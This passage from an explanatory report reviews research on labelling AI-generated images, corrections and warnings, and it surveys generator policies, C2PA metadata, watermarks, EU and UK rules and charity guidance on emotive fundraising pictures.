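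Labelling some AI-generated images can imply that unlabelled ones are authentic, but it may also offset this effect by making people more sceptical of images in general. *It Works When It Works*, which covers two experiments with political images, found that the two effects roughly balanced, so earlier exposure to labels had almost no total effect on whether people thought later, unlabelled AI-generated images were human-made. The effects might not balance on a platform where people have seen labels for years and no longer think about them.

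In the same study, the label made people think that humans had been less involved in creating an image, whether or not AI had generated it. But it did not change how truthful people thought the image was or how willing they were to engage with it.

### Labels that readers miss

A label can only work if people notice and remember it. In the British experiment by Adena and colleagues, a line below the generated picture named DALL·E as the tool. Participants spent over 90 seconds on the page on average, then chose whether to receive the outlet's newsletter, and only afterwards said whether the picture had been AI-generated.

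| Picture with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI-generated picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI-generated picture with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The label raised the share of people who correctly identified the picture as AI-generated by only about six percentage points, and nearly half still got it wrong. The label was therefore very unlikely to have had a large effect on demand for the newsletter.

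Adena and colleagues argue that belief about the picture mattered much more than its real origin. People who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. But some people may have guessed that the outlet used AI because they already had a low opinion of it, especially as they answered the question about the picture after deciding about the newsletter. The study randomly assigned only the pictures and credit lines, so the 10-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how much suspicion harms a news outlet.

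Some readers who noticed the label inferred too much from it. One participant assumed that AI had written the whole article because a line under the picture named an image generator. If a charity labels an illustration, donors may similarly conclude that its figures are invented too. A more specific notice, such as "The picture is AI-generated. The figures come from our clinics", might prevent this.

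### Can a labelled picture still move people?

Most label trials that used pictures measured belief or sharing rather than feelings or moral attitudes. The clearest test of whether a label weakens persuasion used text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans the same AI-written argument for a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

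Almost everyone in the first group, 94.6 percent, believed that AI had written the message, so the label succeeded on perceived origin. It had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was, whether they meant to share it or how far it changed their views. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the average shift in opinion, 9.74 percentage points, by only 0.11 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the unfavourable end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect:

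1.73 / 9.74 ≈ 18 percent

A label might do little to make an argument less persuasive. A reason for allowing colleges to pay athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, so readers who learn that AI produced it have no obvious cause to reject it. The word "expert" may also have made the AI seem trustworthy, and most people had no firm views on the policies.

Unlike with an argument, a picture's origin can be part of the reason to believe it. A photograph of a bombed clinic is evidence that somebody bombed the clinic, and a viewer who learns that the picture is AI-generated loses that evidence. So if an attitude depends on the event having happened, labeling the picture as AI-generated should weaken that attitude more than labeling an argument would, provided people notice and believe the label.

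A picture labelled as AI-generated can still arouse feeling, even when viewers do not accept it as evidence, and it may also affect their attitudes. In Bünzli and Eppler's climate experiments, an AI-origin label reduced viewers' trust in the sender but left their feelings almost unchanged. The manipulated videos of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma damaged opinions of both politicians even though viewers largely disbelieved the videos. Testing whether a labelled picture changes a moral attitude as much as an unlabelled one would require many pictures and a group that sees only the text.

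### Corrections after the picture

A correction goes further than an origin label because it addresses the claim directly. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) tested 212 Americans on 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures and 20 true headlines with real ones. The false headlines were about animals, accidents and natural disasters, and the researchers avoided politics. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 10, learned which headlines were false, and rated them again.

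After corrections, belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13. People had initially believed false headlines more when they found the pictures realistic or thought the pictures were strong evidence, but corrections worked about equally well for all the pictures. This is encouraging because it suggests that better image generators may not make corrections less effective.

The fall is less impressive than it looks, partly because Guo and colleagues told participants, before the second rating, to judge the headlines using the information they had just received. The test therefore partly measured whether people remembered that information and followed instructions. Every participant also saw the correction. If a correction halves belief but only one viewer in five sees it, average belief falls by about a tenth.

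Corrections also worked better than warnings in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which tested a misleading AI-generated article in two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning beforehand reduced trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not reliably reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. A disclaimer did not help either. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but only debunking combined with an advance warning removed it entirely.

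Correcting a false belief may not undo the attitude it helped to create. The fact-check of the Pelosi and Buma videos reduced belief in them but did not restore the politicians' ratings. After a correction, viewers of a fake atrocity picture could likewise accept that the massacre never happened but remain more hostile to the supposed killers. Trials of corrections for such pictures would therefore need to measure support for retaliation as well as belief in the event.

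### Inspecting a picture and advance warnings

Guo and colleagues also found tentative evidence for a simpler measure, asking people to inspect pictures before judging the claims. Participants who first rated how realistic and surprising the pictures were, and how much evidence they provided, gave the false headlines an average belief rating of 4.14. A separate group of 150 who had not rated the pictures averaged 4.41. Belief in true headlines was almost the same in both groups, at 4.81 and 4.78.

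Labels often lack that selectivity. However, the two groups came from separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them, so the groups may not be comparable. The 0.27-point difference is also small, and people who have to rate 40 pictures inspect them much more carefully than people scrolling through a feed.

General education about AI can make people distrust true content as well as false. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, in *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made viewers more inclined to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from true. Such training could harm a charity that publishes a real photograph of a famine as much as a rumour that the photograph is fake would.

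The International Panel on the Information Environment is more optimistic about preparing people in advance. Its meta-analysis found that preventive information, such as brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that AI makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy, reduced the perceived credibility of AI-generated misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, according to Valenzuela and Herasimenka. This would be about 0.3 to 0.7 points on a 7-point scale if answers varied as much as the ratings of picture credibility that Weikmann and colleagues collected. The panel found that labels had modest average effects that varied widely with design and context, as the Social Science Research Council also reports.

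Like much of this research, these figures cover only the credibility of misinformation. Tulin and colleagues' videos could have lowered that credibility while also making people doubt accurate news. The figures also do not measure changes in feeling or moral attitude, so a reduction of 0.43 in credibility cannot be compared with a picture's effect on support for a war.

The best evidence that a warning can protect attitudes comes from conversations with chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. An AI model tried to change participants' views on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the second. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models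 may present information selectively.

The warning reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 36.8 to 59.5. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was about 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. Adding to the warning which side the model would argue for made no reliable difference. The warning did not reliably reduce trust in generative AI in general. Half of the conversations about housing relied on emotional appeals and half on facts. Orchinik and Rand did not find that the warning's effect varied reliably across topics and types of appeal, though they could have missed a modest difference.

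This warning may have worked when the label on AI-written arguments did not because it gave participants a reason to question the author's motives. The label identified the author and even presented it as an expert. This explanation fits the theory of persuasion knowledge, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because one used short messages and the other used conversations. Participants who had just read about manipulation may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds. Still, the results suggest that a warning such as "This campaign chose the picture to make you angry" might protect viewers' attitudes better than the label "AI-generated" would.

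### Pictures that make no factual claim

Most of these measures hardly apply to the famine appeal that pairs a generated picture of a child, labelled "illustration", with accurate figures. A fact-checker has no false statement to correct, and a second label would add nothing. A prompt to inspect the picture might help viewers notice that it provides no evidence about the famine, but the charity never said that it did, and the figures provide that evidence.

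A warning about motives could still work, because it concerns the attempt to persuade rather than the truth of a claim. The closest test is the first Rokia experiment, in which explaining the identifiable victim effect halved gifts to Rokia without raising gifts in response to the figures, so the charity's beneficiaries received less. This is weak evidence from a small experiment, but it points to a clear risk that a warning can make people resist honest appeals as well as manipulative ones.

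Giving viewers context may work better than making them suspicious. A caption stating how common such severe hunger is would correct a misleading impression without casting doubt on the charity. A second picture, of the militia's warehouse, would show viewers another part of the situation. The experiment on the Central African Republic provides some evidence for this, since an article almost removed the photograph's effect on support for intervention, though not its effect on willingness to donate.

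Donors choosing between two programmes could also see how many people each would feed for the same money. A trial could show everyone the labelled illustration and randomly add this comparison, a warning about the charity's motives, or nothing. The better safeguard would be the one that led more people to choose the programme that feeds more, without reducing what they gave, even if the illustration still made them just as sad.

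## Rules and technical safeguards for image generators, platforms and charities

Comparing two famine programmes helps only donors who are already looking at the appeal. Charities, platforms and the developers of image generators can act earlier, between the time someone enters the prompt and the time the picture reaches a viewer.

| Stage | Who can act | What they can do | Main threat addressed |
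|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Developer of the generator | Refuse the request or close the account | False evidence of an atrocity |
| File | Developer or camera maker | Attach signed data or a watermark | False evidence, dismissal of real evidence |
| Publication | Charity, party or ministry | Disclose the use of AI, choose a representative picture | False evidence, emotive advocacy |
| Distribution | Platform | Show labels, limit targeting | False evidence, pictures fitted to each viewer |

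None of these measures is designed to prevent flooding, though a platform that could recognise generated pictures could show fewer of them.

### What generators refuse

Developers' rules differ most on politics. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred political campaigning and lobbying, and Midjourney's terms barred making images for political campaigns or to influence an election. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes when the user meant to deceive, but it did not ban campaigning in general. It allowed exceptions for education, documentary, science and art.

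Under OpenAI's rule, a charity could presumably use an AI-generated picture of a child in a famine to ask for donations, but putting the same picture above a petition for more government aid might count as lobbying. Google's rule depends on whether the picture is used to deceive, so it would probably allow both uses if the charity disclosed that the picture was AI-generated.

Midjourney prohibited gore, and Google's guidelines for its Gemini app ruled out gratuitous violence, real or fictional. OpenAI's published rules for its models allowed extreme gore only in contexts such as news, history and art. But a picture can be emotive without being graphic. The photograph of Alan Kurdi showed no blood, and a generated picture of a child's shoes in rubble would pass a gore filter.

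Rules on generating images of real people have loosened. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o image generation (March 2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, users could generate pictures of adult public figures unless those figures had opted out. Rules of this kind don't cover images of invented victims.

Images of fabricated events are the hardest to police, because a generator cannot reliably check whether a bomb hit a particular street this morning. Even with web search, it may find no reports of a real attack in the first hour, or may find false reports of an attack that never happened.

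Refusing requests by their content cannot separate a charity's appeal from propaganda, since both may ask for "a thin child in a crowded clinic". The difference lies in the caption, the sender and the facts, which the developer may never see. Even a filter that could somehow do much better than chance would mostly refuse honest users. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 such requests come from propagandists, and that the filter refuses 90 percent of theirs and 10 percent of everyone else's. The honest share of refusals would be:

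990 / (990 + 90) ≈ 92 percent

A developer can learn more from an account's history than from a single request, for example if one user requests hundreds of images of massacres in the same town. But that means monitoring the images people make, including those made by journalists and human rights groups with good reasons for unusual requests.

None of these safeguards works on an *open-weight* model, a trained model that its developer publishes for anyone to download. Users can run it on their own computers, remove the filters and retrain it on pictures that the developer excluded. A licence can forbid this, but the developer cannot see who breaks it. Refusals by commercial services therefore mainly stop people who lack the skill or determination to use another model, rather than states at war, which have both.

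### Signed metadata and watermarks

If a generator does make the picture, its developer can attach *provenance data*, machine-readable information on how and by what tool somebody made it. The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. It works in four steps:

1. The generator or camera calculates a *hash* of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
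2. It writes a record containing the hash and statements such as "made with AI" or the time of capture.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

The check fails if someone changes the picture or deletes the words "made with AI" from the record. But anyone can remove the whole record, and people often do so by accident. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can lose its metadata. A screenshot is a new file without the original's record. Even a valid signature proves only who made a statement about the picture, so the statement may still be false.

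A watermark survives better because it is part of the picture. In Google's SynthID, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another detects the resulting pattern. As a simplified example, suppose a watermark consists of 100 hidden yes-or-no marks. In an ordinary photograph, about 50 will match the expected pattern by chance. Only about one ordinary photograph in 3.5 million will have 75 or more matches, so a detector that requires 75 will almost never mislabel one as AI-generated.

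Now suppose that cropping and compression scramble half the marks in a generated picture. The other 50 still match, and about 25 of the scrambled ones match by luck:

50 + (0.5 × 50) = 75

The detector now catches the picture only slightly more than half the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more generated pictures but also mislabel more real photographs as generated. Redrawing the picture with another AI model can remove the pattern altogether, as Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed for several watermarks in 2023.

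A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture is real, especially when someone had a reason to avoid marks. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be generated or real, and 80 percent of generated pictures carry a detectable mark. If the detector finds no mark, the chance that the picture is generated falls from 50 to 17 percent. If the likely source is a propagandist, and only 10 percent of propagandists' generated pictures carry a mark, the chance falls only to 47 percent.

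The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling calls for developers to use both methods. The code doesn't name C2PA, but according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, C2PA is the only technology that meets its description of signed metadata. Developers who sign the code must also offer free detection, keep existing metadata where feasible when their systems transform a picture, and forbid users from deliberately removing it. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn, but the signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make the detectors work together.

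### Proving that a photograph is real

Marking generated pictures does little to help a photographer when the accused calls a real photograph fake. The photographer needs evidence that the picture is real, and a camera can provide some by digitally signing it at the moment of capture. Leica began selling a camera that does this in 2023, and Google added the feature to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. If the photograph of the graves at Minab had carried such a signature, those who called it AI-generated would also have had to explain how someone faked the signature.

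Signing genuine photographs may be a better use of C2PA than marking fakes, because honest photographers want to keep the provenance record, while propagandists want to remove it. However, a signed photograph can still show a staged scene or carry a false caption. Signing can also fail, as it did in September 2025, when Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Z6III camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

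Signatures could also make unsigned photographs less credible, including those from witnesses with old phones. In Iran, where guards searched phones at checkpoints, a witness might have good reason to remove a picture's time and location data. A newsroom that treated unsigned pictures as suspect would most disadvantage the witnesses at greatest risk.

Watermarks can help discredit real evidence. If somebody sharpens a real photograph of an atrocity with an AI editor, the editor may add its watermark, and a detector will report that AI was involved. That report would be true, but a government could present it as proof that the atrocity never happened. Detectors should therefore distinguish edited pictures from wholly generated ones wherever they can.

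### What platforms show

Provenance data helps ordinary viewers only if platforms display it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see this. But displaying every signal can make real images look AI-generated. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs that people had lightly retouched, then changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained.

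Paid advertising is easier to regulate than ordinary posts because regulators can question the buyer. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to show who paid for them and have banned targeting that profiles people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions. The targeting ban is the most direct safeguard against pictures tailored to each viewer. Google and Meta responded to the rules by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta also stopped advertising on social issues, which affected charities that campaign for refugees as well as political parties. The rules do not stop supporters from sharing a campaign's pictures for free.

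### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required *providers*, who put AI systems on the market, to mark generated pictures in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated. *Deployers*, who use AI for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity, must visibly disclose any "deep fake" they produce, and a hidden watermark does not meet this requirement.

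The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that an amending law gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. That period has now ended. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or manipulated picture, recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this definition to people who could plausibly exist, so it can cover the famine child, who never did. Under the guidelines, the publisher need not intend to deceive anyone, and must consider viewers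 who are easier to mislead, such as children and older people. Including invented people fits the law's purpose but stretches the word "existing". The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the definition more narrowly.

Under the guidelines, the charity would probably have to say that AI generated the child in the picture. The word "illustration" doesn't disclose this, since an illustrator could have made the picture by hand. A picture that nobody would mistake for real needs no label, so "All Eyes on Rafah", which shows tents arranged into a slogan, is probably exempt.

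The exemptions leave large gaps. The European Commission says that individuals who post deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity need not label them. Platforms that only distribute other people's pictures have no labelling duty under Article 50, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings among the measures the largest platforms may take against systemic risks. An organisation that commissions an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer. Foreign propagandists are covered if they direct their deep fakes at the EU, but fines may be hard to collect from them. A genuine photograph from an old war, reused with a new caption, does not count as a deep fake.

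Open-source generators must comply with the marking duties, but the duties do not apply to software components that are not complete AI systems. A developer can therefore publish a bare model without marks, and whoever turns it into a working generator becomes responsible for adding them. This makes legal sense but is hard to enforce when that person is anonymous.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models, among the developers that have signed. Midjourney and xAI were not on the list in September 2026. Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization were not on the list for publishers either, though they could comply in other ways.

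China has closed some of the gaps that the EU left open. Since September 2025, platforms there have had to check uploads for signs of AI generation and label what they find, and users have had to declare any AI-generated content they post. But Chinese law also punishes rumours, and a correct label did not protect the publisher of the invented bridge collapse in Chongqing. Broader duties cover more fakes but also give the authorities more power over what people publish.

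### When the picture makes no false claim

Once the charity has labelled the image of the famine child and checked its figures, Article 50 does not limit how sad the picture can make people. Article 5 has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, distort their behaviour, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

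An honest appeal would almost certainly not meet these tests for a prohibited practice. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* says that advertising is not manipulative in itself, and that lawful persuasion may appeal to "reason and emotions" provided that it is transparent and gives accurate information. Giving £10 to a real famine appeal is not significant harm, even if another programme would have fed more people.

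A stronger case would be a system that found donors with dementia and sent each of them the faces most likely to make them give away their savings, because Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age or disability and are likely to cause significant harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that Article 5 does not require an intent to deceive. A system that found a harmful technique by testing thousands of pictures could therefore break the law even if nobody had planned it. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and does not cover pictures of famine.

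British advertising rules go further than the AI Act. The advertising code says advertisements must not cause fear or distress without a justifiable reason, or use a shocking image merely to attract attention. In two Advertising Standards Authority rulings on the children's charity Barnardo's, the issue was not whether the pictures were real. In 2003 the authority ruled against the charity for a digitally created picture of a newborn baby with a cockroach in its mouth, which illustrated child poverty. In 2008 it cleared the charity's distressing television advertisement about child abuse because it thought the subject justified the scenes.

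The same code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. So a charity may have to justify a frightening picture that a political party could print on an election leaflet without breaking the code.

### Guidance for charities

Britain's Fundraising Regulator, which sets the standards for charitable fundraising, published guidance on AI in December 2025. It tells charities to agree an AI policy before they use any AI tools for fundraising, and recommends publishing the policy, particularly where donors could mistake generated content for real people or situations. The regulator also warns about hidden biases and people who use AI to raise money for criminal purposes, according to Civil Society's *Regulator urges charities to publish AI fundraising policies amid bad actor fears* (2025).

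*New guidance for charities using Artificial Intelligence in fundraising* (Foulkes, 2025) reports that the regulator also encourages charities to make it clear when content is AI-generated. This disclosure is more useful than a policy on a website, which does little for a donor who sees the image of the famine child in a feed, because donors can act on it when they are deciding whether to give.

Under the Fundraising Regulator's guidance, charities remain accountable for AI outputs that agencies and other third parties produce, as Withers' *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising* (2026) explains. The British guidance is stricter than Article 50 on this point. UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator said companies selling AI tools, training or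 advice to charities should also reflect its guidance.

Older codes on pictures of poverty deal with dignity and consent. The best known in Europe is the *Code of Conduct on Images and Messages*, adopted in 2006 by CONCORD, a confederation of European aid organisations. It asks members to obtain the full understanding, participation and permission of the people they show, to represent situations truthfully and in context, and to avoid stereotypes and sensationalism. In 2019, Bond published more detailed guidelines on getting consent from the people pictured.

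The rule on consent is meant to give the people a picture represents some say in how donors see them. A generated child cannot give or refuse permission, so a charity could claim to have met the rule without asking anybody, but it would have missed that purpose. Families at the clinic could still say whether the generated child looks like their children and whether they would prefer the appeal to show something else. The rules on truth and stereotypes apply in full, and they matter more because the charity chooses the child's skin, clothes and surroundings.

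SOFII's *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery* describes advice from The Saltways, a film company that works only with charities and wrote it after talking to British charity teams. Such guidance is voluntary, and a charity that follows it may raise less than a rival that tests many generated faces and publishes the saddest. Charities would therefore find a rule easier to keep if it applied to all of them.

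### The free-expression objection

Restrictions on emotive pictures can silence the people with the best reasons to upset an audience. The Congo campaign needed Alice Harris's photograph of the severed hand and foot to be shocking. Under a rule against excessive emotion, somebody would have had to decide how upset the British public ought to be about the Congo, and Leopold's allies would probably have argued that the photograph broke the rule. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

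American courts have objected to compulsory labels. A 2024 California law against deceptive AI-generated election content required parodies to carry a disclosure. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued. In August 2025 the judge struck the law down for violating the constitutional right to free speech, noting that a disclosure of the required size would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video.

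Defenders of labels can reasonably reject the claim that all labelling is censorship, since a label leaves the picture in place and gives viewers a fact they would want to know. But a label can also reduce trust in even honest senders. The EU's lighter rule for evidently artistic or satirical deep fakes is a sensible compromise because it requires a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

Another reply is that free expression also serves the audience, and a few rich or powerful speakers can drown out the rest. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of this argument in 2013, when it upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. The rejected advertisement, from Animal Defenders International, showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage and then a chimpanzee in the same position. It was emotive but contained no obvious false claim, and the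 law kept it off television because the sender was political. The majority noted that the group could still use other media. But the ban had blocked a campaign group rather than a rich party, which suggests that a rule meant to protect debate can easily restrict a moral appeal.

The objection is strongest against limits on emotive pictures in general, because experiments have not shown that honest ones do enough harm to justify giving a government that power. It is much weaker against rules on invented evidence, because a fake picture of a massacre misleads people about the facts they need to form a moral view. Even these rules should require proof that the picture is false, since governments have called real pictures fake.

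A private company that refuses to generate a picture of a massacre is not censoring anyone in the legal sense, and it has its own reasons not to help propagandists. But if a handful of companies supply most generators, their shared rules could keep some subjects out of generated pictures altogether. Open-weight models reduce that danger by giving campaigners an alternative, though propagandists can use them too.
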